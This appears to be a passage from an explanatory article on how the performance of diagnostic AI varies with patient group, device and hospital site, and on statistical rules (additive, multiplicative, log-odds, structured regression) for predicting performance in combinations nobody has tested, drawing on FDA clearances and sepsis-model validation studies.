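# Predicting AI failure in untested combinations of patient, device and site

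## Why most combinations of patient, device and site are never tested

Diagnostic AI systems read medical data, most often images, and estimate whether a patient has a disease. Their accuracy varies with the patient, the device that recorded the data, and the hospital where it was recorded. Developers usually test these conditions one at a time, but every real case combines all three. Researchers in medical AI have not settled whether good results on each condition carry over to the combination. The same question arises in robotics, where a robot may have handled a certain object and worked in certain lighting, but never handled that object in that lighting.

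Saige-Dx, DeepHealth's program for marking suspected cancers on mammograms, is a recent example. In June 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared a version with two main additions. The program now accepts images from Siemens machines, and it can compare a woman's current mammogram with an earlier one to discard false marks. DeepHealth tested each addition in its own study. According to the agency's summary (FDA 2026), the Siemens study covered 2,425 mammograms, of which 509 came from Siemens machines and 172 showed breasts in the densest of four categories. The study of earlier exams covered 684 patients, 22 of them in the densest category, and all the images came from GE or Hologic machines. No test case paired a Siemens machine with an earlier exam, so the program was never tested on that pairing in women with the densest breasts.

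Both studies met their targets, and DeepHealth reported similar performance across breast densities, ages, racial groups and manufacturers, each considered separately. These results do not imply that the program fails in the missing combination. However, the comparison step deletes marks, and in dense tissue, on unfamiliar-looking images, it could conceivably match a growing tumour to an old harmless shadow and delete the tumour's mark. This is speculation, but neither study could have caught such an error.

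### Terms and measures

A *factor* is a condition of use that can vary, such as patient group, device or site. A *level* is one value of a factor, so Siemens is a level of the factor "device". A *combination* consists of one level from each factor. A test case is *labelled* if the testers know its true diagnosis, and a combination is *untested* if no labelled test case has it.

Suppose a model detects 90% of cancers under reference conditions, 86% when only the patients are older, and 87% when only the scanner is new. These losses of 4 and 3 points are *separate effects*, the changes in performance when one factor moves from its reference level and the others stay fixed. Adding them gives a prediction of 83% for older patients on the new scanner. If the model actually detected 70%, the 13-point shortfall would be an *interaction*, the gap between performance in a combination and what the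 separate effects predict. Its size depends on the *scale*, which is how the effects are combined (added, multiplied, or added as log-odds).

Four performance measures recur in this literature. *Sensitivity* is the share of sick patients the model flags. *Specificity* is the share of healthy patients it does not flag. The *AUC*, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random sick case scores above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. *Calibration* is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated model, about 20% of patients assigned a 20% risk have the disease.

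These measures can differ widely. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) describes an imaging model that had 89% accuracy and 95% specificity for men with a high body mass index, but only 10% sensitivity, give or take 10 points. The figures imply that about 7% of these men were sick, so the model could miss nearly all the sick men and still be right 89% of the time. The AUC was 0.77, so a lower cut-off for flagging patients would have caught more of the sick men.

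*External validation* means testing a finished model on data from a place, time or population not used to build it. *Finding Holes*, a study of a model that detects a sieve-like growth pattern in prostate cancer, reports a typical result. The AUC fell from 0.97 on the internal validation set to 0.90 on three outside cohorts. Sensitivity barely changed (92% to 90%), but specificity fell from 93% to 70%. An outside cohort typically differs from the internal cohort in its patients, equipment and labelling practices all at once. External validation therefore tests a few new combinations, each as a whole, and a fall in performance does not by itself show which factor caused it.

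A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data on which people built or tested a model and the data it meets in use. Writing x for the input and y for the label, the literature distinguishes three kinds:

- The inputs change, P(x). *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* gives the example of a new scanner or scanning protocol.
- The disease becomes more or less common, P(y), as happened during the COVID-19 pandemic.
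- The link between input and label changes, P(y given x). Two hospitals with different definitions of sepsis will attach different labels to the same temperature and blood pressure.

A change in prevalence can sharply reduce the share of a program's alerts that are correct, even when sick and healthy patients look exactly as they did before. Aidoc's BriefCase-Triage flags scans that show an unsuspected blood clot in the lung. In the file that FDA released in February 2025, sensitivity was 91.7% and specificity 91.4% on 498 scans, about half of which showed a clot. At that prevalence, about 91% of the program's alerts would be correct. The file gives the share of correct alerts as 22.2%, which, at the same sensitivity and specificity, corresponds to a clot in roughly one scan in 38. Moving to a new combination of patient, device and site can cause all three kinds of shift at once.

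### Counting the combinations

Eight patient groups, six devices and 20 sites make 8 × 6 × 20 = 960 combinations. A test set of 5,000 cases is large for this field, but if the cases are spread evenly, each combination has only about five. The shortage is worse for sensitivity, which can be measured only on patients who have the disease. If one patient in ten has it, the test set includes 500 such patients, so at least 460 combinations have none.

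The same 5,000 cases look ample when each factor is considered separately, with 625 per patient group, about 830 per device and 250 per site. The three factors have only 34 levels in total (8 + 6 + 20). Adding a fourth factor with three levels would raise that total to 37 but triple the number of combinations to 2,880.

Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, calculated how many patients are needed to test software that detects tuberculosis on X-rays. They estimate that measuring a sensitivity near 90% to within 5 percentage points requires at least 139 infected patients in each group being compared, or about 1,400 patients per group if one in ten is infected. Testing 960 combinations to the same standard at that infection rate would require more than 1.3 million patients.

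Nor does a good average offer much protection. Walston and colleagues give a formula for the lowest sensitivity that a group can have under a given overall figure:

S_min = 1 − (1 − S_overall) / x

Here x is the group's share of the test cases (strictly, of the sick ones). With an overall sensitivity of 84%, a group that makes up 47% of the cases could have a sensitivity as low as 66%, and a group that makes up 14% could have a sensitivity of zero. A model could miss every sick patient in a combination that contains 1/960 of them and still have an overall sensitivity of 99.9%. These are worst cases, not estimates, but large gaps do occur. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found a difference of 0.262 in AUC between demographic groups in a set of 99,492 hospital records of patients with diabetes.

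Real data are far less even than the arithmetic assumes. Some patients are rare in the hospitals that supply the data. In the training portion of MIMIC-CXR, a widely used chest X-ray collection from a single Boston hospital, *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) counts 25,141 cases from White men and 1,221 from Asian women. A combination can also be missing even when each part of it is present. In the study's samples, two of the four collections list race but include nobody under 18. The other two include children, close to 2,000 in each, but do not list race. None of the four therefore has a usable case for testing how a model performs on Black children.

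Test data are just as unevenly spread across devices. *Automated identification of MRI series using a hierarchical modular machine-learning pipeline* reports results for 2,272 cases from Siemens scanners and 22 from Toshiba scanners. The 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from 84% to 87% for Siemens and from 59% to 91% for Toshiba, so accuracy on Toshiba scanners could be slightly better than on Siemens scanners or much worse. In heart ultrasound, *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (2025) reports intervals 21 points wide for White patients and between 67 and 100 points wide for other groups, and a 100-point interval rules out no possible value.

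Site and device are also correlated. A hospital tends to own scanners from one or two makers, so many pairings of site and scanner have no cases because they do not exist yet. When the hospital buys a new scanner, it creates one of these pairings, and someone then needs to know whether the AI will fail on it.

Even a broad test set can have few cases for each combination of patient, device and site. Annalise Enterprise, a program that moves urgent chest X-rays up the reading list, had a test set of 3,252 cases from four US hospital networks and ten makes of equipment, according to FDA (2025). Between 80% and 85% of the patients in its cohorts were White. Aidoc's 498 scans came from six sites and four makes of scanner. With two sexes, that gives 48 combinations, with an average of ten scans in each, including five with a clot. The file gives sex and scanner make in separate tables, so a reader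 cannot tell how many of the 48 combinations had no scans.

### How little evidence authorized devices carry

Even among AI devices on the market, few are linked to a registered trial. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, examined the public evidence for every AI device that FDA had authorized by December 5, 2025. They took the devices from FDA's database and a radiology catalogue, searched the medical literature for studies of patient outcomes, and collected the trial registrations listed on the devices' FDA pages. Of the 1,357 devices, 34 (2.5%) had a link to a registered trial. Radiology accounts for 1,059 of the devices but only three of the trials.

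Of the 34 trials, 25 enrolled 500 people or fewer and 23 took place only in the United States. Nine reported a subgroup analysis, most often by sex (five trials) or age (four). Three had a primary endpoint that matters directly to patients, such as survival or major illness, while 28 used diagnostic accuracy or another indirect measure. Almost all the trials excluded children, and 42% of the cardiovascular trials excluded pregnant women. Excluding a group leaves every combination that includes it untested. In the example above, excluding one of the eight patient groups would leave 120 combinations untested.

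Abulibdeh and colleagues counted registered trials. They did not search systematically for unregistered studies and had no access to manufacturers' private studies. They also had no comparison group of devices without AI, so their count cannot show whether AI devices are unusual in this respect. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* used a looser definition of evidence and found a much higher figure. It covered the 903 devices on FDA's list in August 2024, and 505 of them (56%) had a clinical performance study at the time of clearance, according to Hayes (2025) in *Study: Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices cleared by FDA*.

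But even a device with a performance study may have been tested under very few conditions. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, read the FDA summaries of 691 devices cleared up to July 2023. Only 18% of the summaries gave the number of test sites, and the median among those was four. Fewer than half gave a sample size, and the median among those was 300. Only 9% gave results for separate patient groups, though the share rose from 2.5% before 2021 to 19% from 2021 on.

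Published studies do little to fill the gap. Walston and colleagues collected 545 validation studies of 252 commercial radiology products and found 77 that gave both the results and the number of patients for any group defined by sex, age or race. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* (Kikuchi, Walston and colleagues, 2026) checked the package inserts of all 20 radiology AI products approved in Japan. Three inserts broke down results by scanner maker, and none did so by age, sex, ethnicity or site.

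All these counts concern one factor at a time, and researchers who look for weak spots also tend to check one factor at a time. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026), for instance, reports the gap between the best and worst subgroup separately for age, sex, race and scanner maker. Since even single-factor results are scarce, results for patient group, device and site together are unlikely to be common.

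### Four responses

Researchers and hospitals have proposed four ways of dealing with untested combinations. The first is to measure how much each patient group, device and site changes performance, then combine those changes by a formula to predict the result. The second is to test the combinations that matter most, using simulated cases where real ones are lacking. The third is to take data the new setting already has, often without diagnoses attached, and estimate performance from how they differ from the tested data. The fourth is for each hospital to check the system on its own cases before use and again at intervals, a practice called *local validation*, which the World Health Organization has also urged.

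## How much performance changes with patient group, device and site taken singly

All four responses start from measurements of how performance changes when one condition changes. These measurements vary in quality. Studies comparing two scanners often use a different set of patients for each, and some reported differences are no larger than chance would produce.

### Device

The cleanest way to isolate a device's effect is to record the same cases on different devices. In *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model*, Campanella, Kumar and colleagues (2025) did this with EAGLE, a model that uses microscope slides of lung tumours to estimate whether the tumour has a mutation in the EGFR gene, which affects the choice of drug. The Mount Sinai hospitals in New York had already scanned the slides on a Philips machine, and the researchers rescanned them on machines from Aperio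 and Pramana. The AUC was 0.870 on the Philips scans, 0.877 on the Aperio and 0.884 on the Pramana.

In this paired design, the patient, stain, hospital and laboratory result stay the same for each slide, so a change in its score must come from the scanning. If the Philips and Pramana slides had come from different groups of patients, a difference in scores might have arisen because one group's tumours were easier to classify. Pairing also makes a small effect easier to detect, because the differences between patients largely cancel out.

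The pairing was incomplete because some slides failed to scan on the second and third machines. The three AUCs were computed from 294, 241 and 259 slides, 224 of which were scanned on all three machines. With this many slides, the gap of 0.014 between the best and worst scanner is too small to distinguish from chance.

The scores of individual slides varied between scanners more than one would expect from the AUCs. On the 224 shared slides, the Aperio and Pramana scores had a correlation of 0.935, but each had a correlation of only about 0.83 with the Philips scores. At 0.83, roughly 30% of the variation in one scanner's scores is unrelated to the other's. The Philips scans came first, so ageing of the slides may explain some of the difference. AUC measures only ranking, so it would not change if a scanner raised every score by the same amount. But such a shift could change which patients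 get a rapid genetic test, because a hospital using EAGLE would skip the test when the score fell below one cut-off or above another.

Unpaired comparisons are much weaker evidence. *Deep learning–based CT lesion analysis and radiological burden stratification* (Zheng and Zakaria, 2026) reported no significant difference between scanner makers in how well a model outlined lung damage on CT scans. The external test set had 28 scans from GE machines, 26 from Siemens and 23 from Philips, all of different patients. A moderate difference could easily have gone undetected in groups that small.

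In *Scanner agnostic large-scale evaluation of MS lesion delineation tool for clinical MRI*, Hindsholm, Andersen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model performs worse on a scanner missing from its training data. They trained one model to outline multiple sclerosis lesions on images from seven MRI scanners used by one Copenhagen hospital, then trained seven more models, each without one of the scanners. They compared each restricted model with the full model on the same patients from the omitted scanner. Performance did not fall significantly for any scanner, including the only one made by Philips. With about 15 test patients per scanner, though, the experiment could have missed a modest loss.

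In 2018, De Fauw and colleagues reported that a model trained on retinal scans from one type of scanner failed on scans from a second type until they retrained the part that turns a raw scan into a map of the tissues. They did not need to retrain the part that uses the map to recommend a referral.

Device effects can thus range from almost nothing to outright failure. Variety in the training data is a plausible reason for the difference, since the Copenhagen models were always trained on data from six other scanners. EAGLE fits this explanation less well, because its developers tuned it only on slides from Aperio machines and it did just as well on the other two makes. However, they started from a large general model of pathology images and attribute much of EAGLE's robustness to it.

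### Patient group

Some of the best recent evidence on patient groups comes from software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic medical records to many US hospitals, sells a model that gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 minutes. For *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), Dutta, McMurry and colleagues ran the model's second version on 198,494 hospital visits at Mass General Brigham, a US group of nine hospitals, without showing clinicians the scores.

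The AUC was 0.90 for women and 0.88 for men. It was 0.92 for Black patients and 0.88 for White patients, and 0.92 for Hispanic patients and 0.89 for non-Hispanic patients. The 95% confidence intervals do not overlap in any of these pairs, so the differences are probably real, but they are small. For multiracial patients and those of other races, the interval is wide (0.85 to 0.94) because only 36 of them had sepsis, so the AUC for this group could be the best in the study or the worst of any racial group.

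Performance varied much more with how sick the patients were. The AUC was 0.74 among patients whom triage nurses judged to need immediate care and 0.95 among those in the "less urgent" category. This may be because most patients in the first category look very ill, so those with sepsis stand out less. Illness may also explain some of the demographic differences. The model generally ranked patients less well in groups where sepsis was more common, and White patients had sepsis in 3.3% of visits, compared with 2.1% for Black patients.

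Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, saw the same pattern in four other US health systems. They compared patients by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found that AUC mostly followed each group's sepsis rate, with no major departure for any demographic group.

EAGLE's results also varied more with the disease than with the device. The AUC was 0.90 on samples from the original lung tumour and 0.75 on samples from places where the cancer had spread. The gap was almost the same in a later set of 765 slides (0.896 against 0.760), and it is about ten times the gap between scanners.

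Demographic differences can be larger in other models than in the sepsis studies. The gap that Bellibatlu and colleagues found between groups of diabetes patients is several times larger than any demographic difference in Dutta and colleagues' study. Groups with similar AUCs can also differ in sensitivity, because a single cut-off will miss a larger share of sick patients in a group with lower scores.

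### Site

EAGLE's AUC varied over a range seven times as wide between hospitals as between scanners. It was 0.870 at Mount Sinai on the Philips scans, 0.808 at the Technical University of Munich and 0.772 at Sahlgrenska University Hospital in Sweden, a range of almost 0.10. But the European test sets were small, with 76 images from 41 patients in Munich and 95 slides at Sahlgrenska. If a third of the Swedish slides had the mutation, the 95% interval for the Swedish AUC is roughly 0.66 to 0.88 by a standard approximation. That includes the Mount Sinai figure, so these data do not establish that EAGLE works less well in Sweden.

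Larger studies give strong evidence that performance can change with site. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai and Indiana University. They trained one model on NIH images and another on Mount Sinai images, then tested both on images from all three sites. The NIH model's AUC fell from 0.750 on new NIH images to 0.695 on Mount Sinai images. The Mount Sinai model's AUC fell from 0.802 on Mount Sinai images to 0.717 on NIH images.

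The second fall is larger, but much of it probably comes from the NIH images or their labels, since even the model trained at NIH reached only 0.750 on them. The Mount Sinai model scored only 0.033 lower, and the two intervals overlap. At Mount Sinai, the NIH model scored 0.107 lower than the local model, about twice the 0.055 fall in its own score from NIH to Mount Sinai. The change in a model's own score between sites can therefore overstate or understate how badly it has transferred. The Indiana results are largely inconclusive because only 39 images there showed pneumonia and the intervals are about 0.16 wide.

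Zech and colleagues also trained a model on NIH and Mount Sinai images together. It had an AUC of 0.931 on a mixed test set from the two sites, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. The AUC was higher on the mixed set because 34% of the Mount Sinai images had a pneumonia label, compared with about 1% of the NIH images, so a model could do well by recognising the hospital. Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

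A network trained to recognise the hospital did so correctly for more than 99.9% of the images from the two sites, in part from metal markers that technicians place beside the patient. A model trained to detect disease could therefore use the hospital's identity as a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease.

To test whether models would use this shortcut, the researchers built training sets that differed only in how pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals. When the pneumonia rate was 5% at both, the AUC was 0.739 on the mixed test set and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the mixed set and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The rise is far too large to be chance. The drop is less certain because the intervals for 0.732 and 0.641 overlap, but the unequal split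 clearly made the model look much better than it was.

Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for the first version of its sepsis model, based on three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) collected the outside tests. In one of these, Andrew Wong and others (2021) measured an AUC of 0.63 (interval 0.62 to 0.64) on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged only a third of the patients with sepsis.

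*Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction* (Lyons and colleagues, 2023) compared nine hospitals in one network, using more than 800,000 patient encounters from January 2020 to June 2022. Patel and colleagues obtained each hospital's results from Lyons and colleagues. The AUC ranged from 0.54, barely better than guessing, to 0.72. No hospital's interval was wider than 0.03, so chance cannot explain the range.

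The Epic sepsis model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish in patients already very sick. That would agree with the later results for patient groups, but nine hospitals is a small sample for separating the effects of three related traits.

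The link with sepsis rates also depends heavily on two hospitals. Both had sepsis rates of about 12%, and their AUCs were the lowest of the nine, at 0.54 and 0.56. The correlation between sepsis rate and AUC is about −0.8 across all nine hospitals, but only about −0.2 without those two. Among the other seven, one hospital with a sepsis rate of 6.5% had an AUC of 0.60, while another with a rate of 8.2% had an AUC of 0.70. A hospital's sepsis rate would therefore have been a poor guide to performance in most of this network.

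Wong and colleagues tested the second version in 2026 on 227,091 encounters. It did better than the first version at all four health systems, but the differences between systems remained.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
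| Score cut-off that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that cut-off | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The AUC intervals extend about 0.01 on either side, so the spread from 0.82 to 0.92 is much larger than sampling error would explain. The cut-offs may matter more to a hospital. Michigan catches 60% of cases at a cut-off of 14, and would catch fewer if it copied Emory's cut-off of 37.

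However, each health system had first tuned its own copy of the model on its own past patients, so the table mixes differences between sites with differences between copies. Mass General Brigham trained one copy for all nine of its hospitals, and its AUC was 0.88 at academic hospitals, 0.90 at community hospitals and 0.89 at small rural "critical access" hospitals. These averages by hospital type may hide larger differences between individual hospitals.

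Other Epic models vary by site too. Patel and colleagues list AUCs from 0.72 to 0.85 across seven Yale New Haven hospitals for a score that predicts when a patient will deteriorate. For a model that predicts readmission, AUCs ranged only from 0.72 to 0.76 across three Duke hospitals.

A model's performance may appear to fall at a new site partly because the original study overestimated it. *Artificial intelligence for opportunistic screening of osteoporosis across multiple imaging modalities* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 57 studies of models that detect weak bones on scans taken for other reasons. Smaller studies and those from a single centre tended to report higher AUCs, and only 36% had external validation. If a small study overestimates a model's performance, a later test elsewhere will show a fall even if the new site has no effect.

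### What a site effect contains

Hospitals differ in their patients, disease prevalence, equipment, case labelling and workflow. A site effect combines the consequences of all these differences, and some can offset others, so two hospitals may have the same AUC for different reasons.

The mix of patients can change the AUC even when the software is the same. At Mass General Brigham, the AUC was 0.92 among emergency patients who went home and 0.75 among those admitted from the emergency department. The overall AUC was 0.89, partly because it includes many comparisons between a very sick patient and one well enough to go home. A hospital that tested the model only on admitted patients would therefore report a much lower AUC than one that included everyone. A higher disease rate does not by itself change the AUC, but it often comes with sicker patients, as it did in the sepsis studies.

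Patients also differ between departments. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* compares nine services in one hospital. In the emergency department, 95.1% of the clinical variables were significantly associated with sepsis, compared with 37.7% in intensive care. Statistical significance depends on the number of patients as well as the strength of the association, so these percentages may exaggerate the contrast. Still, some familiar signs, such as the white blood cell count, did not distinguish septic patients from others in certain services. The same model could therefore perform differently in two hospitals that have the same departments in different proportions.

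The definition used to label patients can change measured performance almost as much as the choice of hospital. Dutta and colleagues checked the same scores for the same patients against three official definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.85 under the definition that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses for surveillance, 0.89 under the Sepsis-3 research definition and 0.94 under one based on Medicare's quality rules. That 0.09 spread is almost as wide as the one across the four health systems in the table, all of which used Sepsis-3. The definition also changed the gap between community and academic hospitals, which was 0.02 under Sepsis-3 and 0.05 under the surveillance definition.

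The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports one of the Michigan researchers as saying that Epic's analysis of its first model used a different definition of sepsis, based on billing codes, but was not wrong. Some of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's may therefore come from the difference in definition.

Labelling affects image models as well. Hindsholm and colleagues scored their model by how closely its outlines overlapped with experts' outlines, where 1 is a perfect match. The model scored 0.82 on one set of patients and 0.68 on another, although both sets came from the same hospital and the same seven scanners. People labelled the first set by correcting outlines that an early version of the model had produced, while a specialist outlined the second set by hand. The patients also differed, but the labelling probably explains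 much of the gap, since corrected outlines are likely to resemble the model's own.

Better labels can also raise measured performance at a new site. *Deep learning for classification of pediatric chest radiographs by WHO’s standardized methodology* describes a pediatric pneumonia model whose AUC was 5% to 11% higher on outside images than on those from its own source. The researchers traced this to the outside set having more images on which the human readers agreed. Those images were presumably clearer cases, so the higher AUC does not necessarily mean the model worked better for the children there.

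Workflow determines what data a model has when it makes a prediction. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a study of 77,000 adults in which Epic's model looked accurate partly because the evaluation counted predictions made after patients had received tests or treatment, when clinicians already suspected sepsis. If one hospital orders tests earlier than another, the same model will have different data about equally sick patients.

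Laboratory routines have a similar effect on the second version. Epic advises against using its scores in the first hour if no blood count is available, and Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. This removed 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30.1% at Michigan, so the AUCs leave out cases for which the model had no reliable score in time.

Equipment often varies together with the other causes of a site effect. At Mount Sinai, the inpatient wards used portable X-ray machines from Konica Minolta, while the emergency department used machines from Fujifilm, which stored images with the colours inverted. A network could tell the two departments' images apart every time. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards, at 41% of portable X-rays against 33% in the emergency department. Comparing the two makes would therefore also have meant comparing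 two groups of patients. If the hospital replaced the Fujifilm machines, its site effect could change even if its patients and labelling stayed the same.

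## The case for predicting combinations from separate effects

If the effects of patient group, device and site add up, the results for all 960 combinations counted earlier can be calculated from 32 numbers: one result under reference conditions, seven group effects, five device effects and 19 site effects. The 500 sick patients in that example would provide about 16 patients for each number. Describing the table completely would take another 928 numbers, all of them interactions (263 between two factors and 665 among all three). People who favour predicting from separate effects expect most of these interactions to be small enough to ignore.

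Doctors already make predictions of this kind about treatments. Huitfeldt (2022), in *Mindel C. Sheps*, points out that the Cochrane Handbook and the GRADE guidelines, two standard guides to medical evidence, recommend combining a patient's baseline risk with the relative risk from trials. The trials may have included few patients with that baseline risk, so the method relies on the treatment changing risk by the same proportion in everyone.

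Factorial experiments, in which researchers vary several factors and test them in combination, provide some evidence that interactions are uncommon. Li's MIT doctoral thesis, *System regularities in design of experiments and their applications*, analysed 113 data sets from published factorial experiments. Li, Sudarsanam and Frey published the analysis as an article in 2006. About two in five separate effects were active, meaning too large to be plausible noise, compared with about one in nine two-way interactions and an even smaller share of three-way interactions.

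These figures only partly support the view. The experiments mostly concerned physical and industrial processes, and AI programs may behave differently. A low rate can also produce many interactions when there are many pairs. If one in nine of the 263 two-way interactions were active, there would be about 29 of them, almost as many as there are separate effects. Li and colleagues also found that interactions were more common between factors that were each active on their own. A scanner and a patient group that each lower performance are therefore more likely to interact than two conditions that do no harm alone.

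### Five prediction rules

A hypothetical cancer detection program has a sensitivity of 92% under reference conditions, 86% when only the scanner is new, and 84% in a certain patient group on the old scanner. Nobody has tested that group on the new scanner. Five simple rules for predicting the sensitivity there from these three numbers give five different results.

| Rule | Calculation | Predicted sensitivity | Missed per 1,000 cancers |
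|---|---|---|---|
| Add the effects | 86 + 84 − 92 | 78% | 220 |
| Multiply success rates | 0.86 × 0.84 / 0.92 | 78.5% | 215 |
| Multiply miss rates | 0.14 × 0.16 / 0.08 = 0.28 missed | 72% | 280 |
| Add log-odds | odds of 6.14 × 5.25 / 11.5 = 2.80 | about 74% | 263 |
| Take the worse single condition | lower of 86 and 84 | 84% | 160 |

The odds in the fourth rule are the share of cancers caught divided by the share missed, so a sensitivity of 92% gives odds of 92/8, or 11.5. Adding log-odds is the same as multiplying odds. If a hospital required a sensitivity of at least 75%, the program would pass under three of the rules and fail under the other two.

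Each of the first four rules is exactly right when there is no interaction on its own scale. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* gives the definitions for response rates. Write p00 for the rate under reference conditions, p10 and p01 for the rates when one condition changes, and p11 for the rate when both do. "No interaction" then means

- p11 − p10 − p01 + p00 = 0 when effects add
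- (p11 × p00) / (p10 × p01) = 1 when rates multiply
- the same ratio equals 1, with odds in place of rates, when log-odds add.

Suppose a test later finds a sensitivity of 75% in the untested pair. That is 3 points lower than adding the effects predicts and 3 points higher than multiplying the miss rates predicts, so the interaction is harmful on the additive scale and helpful on the multiplicative scale. *Annual Research Review*, an article on developmental disorders in children, also warns that the direction of an interaction can change with the scale.

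Nor can a tester usually avoid the problem by finding a pair with no interaction on any scale. If both factors affect the outcome, an interaction must exist on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale or both, as *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains. A little algebra shows why:

multiplied prediction − added prediction = (first change × second change) / reference rate

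The right-hand side is zero only if one of the changes is zero. For success rates it is 0.06 × 0.08 / 0.92, or about half a percentage point. For miss rates it is 0.06 × 0.08 / 0.08, or 6 percentage points. The choice of scale therefore matters most for programs that miss very few cases under reference conditions.

### Choosing a scale

The best guide to the scale on which to combine the effects is how the conditions cause misses. Suppose sensitivity starts at 92% and each condition only turns some detections into misses, with the new scanner losing 6 in every 100 cancers and the patient group 8. If the two never affect the same cancer, the losses add and sensitivity falls to 78%. If they act independently, a few cancers are affected by both, and multiplying success rates gives the correct sensitivity of 78.5%. If every cancer lost because of the scanner would have been lost in this patient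 group anyway, sensitivity is 84%, the same as in the worse single condition.

A prediction below 78% can be right only if the program misses some cancers under both conditions together that it catches under either alone. This could easily happen. The program might score a faint tumour just above the cut-off for flagging it, and each condition might lower the score slightly, so that only the two together take it below the cut-off. If the scores of sick patients follow a logistic (bell-shaped) curve and each condition lowers all of them by a fixed amount, adding log-odds gives exactly the right prediction. A normal curve gives almost the same answer, about 75%.

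The physician and biostatistician Mindel Sheps considered a similar choice for medical treatments in 1958. *Shall we count the living or the dead?* (2021) justifies her answer. Under certain assumptions about what switches an effect on or off, an exposure that raises the risk of a bad outcome multiplies the share of people who escape it by a stable factor, while an exposure that lowers the risk multiplies the share who suffer it by a stable factor. If the bad outcome is a missed cancer, this argument favours multiplying success rates for a scanner that causes misses, and multiplying miss rates for one that prevents them. However, it assumes that the conditions act independently, which can fail, as in the case of the faint tumour.

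If a program works in stages, its design can also help in choosing a scale. *Annual Research Review* recommends the multiplicative scale when factors act at successive stages. In the retinal system of De Fauw and colleagues, if the scanner affected only the tissue map and the patient's disease affected only the referral advice, a correct result would require both stages to succeed, and their success rates would multiply. The same review considers the additive scale appropriate for public health because it shows how many people are affected. That is a good reason to report the expected number of extra misses, but it does not make the additive prediction more accurate.

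Some rules can also give impossible answers. Huitfeldt notes that multiplying risks can produce a probability above 1, and that the prediction depends on whether one counts successes or failures. In the example, if two conditions each raised the miss rate from 8% to 30%, multiplying would predict a miss rate of 112.5%. Adding large losses can also make the predicted sensitivity negative. Adding effects on the log-odds scale always gives a probability between 0 and 1, but the prediction can still be wrong.

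Testers who already have results for some combinations can check which rule predicts those best, but this takes a lot of data. If each of the three sensitivities in the example came from 200 sick patients, the sampling errors would combine to give a 95% interval of about 8 points either side of the additive prediction, wide enough to include all five predictions. With 2,000 sick patients in each condition, the interval would extend only about 2.5 points either way, and the choice of rule would add more uncertainty than sampling error.

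Testing the pair directly on 200 sick patients would give an interval of about 6 points either way, narrower than the prediction's. Direct testing is therefore better than predicting a single combination from three measurements if it takes no more work than one of them. Prediction is more useful when the same measurements serve many combinations, or when nobody can obtain cases from the untested combination.

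### Structured regression

Real test data usually include some cases from many combinations, and a method that predicts from separate effects should use those cases. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) developed such a method in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*. It starts from separate effects and departs from them where the data provide enough evidence. They designed it for groups defined by race, age and sex, but the factors could equally be scanner and hospital. *meval* (2025), a software toolbox for finding weak spots in models, already treats technical parameters and demographic traits as factors to combine.

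The method first splits the test cases into groups and computes the performance measure, Z_a, for each group a of n_a cases. These plain estimates are correct on average but very noisy in small groups, because their variance is roughly σ²/n_a. To estimate σ², the researchers repeatedly resample the cases within each group and average the results, giving larger groups more weight.

Next, they describe each group with indicator features, each equal to 1 if a trait applies and 0 if it does not. Their main example has four racial groups, four age bands and two sexes, making 32 groups. Ten indicators represent the individual traits, and 32 more represent the groups themselves. The estimate for Hispanic women over 80 is thus the sum of a constant, one term each for Hispanic patients, women and patients over 80, and a term for this group alone, which allows for an interaction. The model can also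 include features that might be innocent explanations for a difference, such as the average number of diagnoses per patient in each group.

To choose the sizes of the terms, the method minimises

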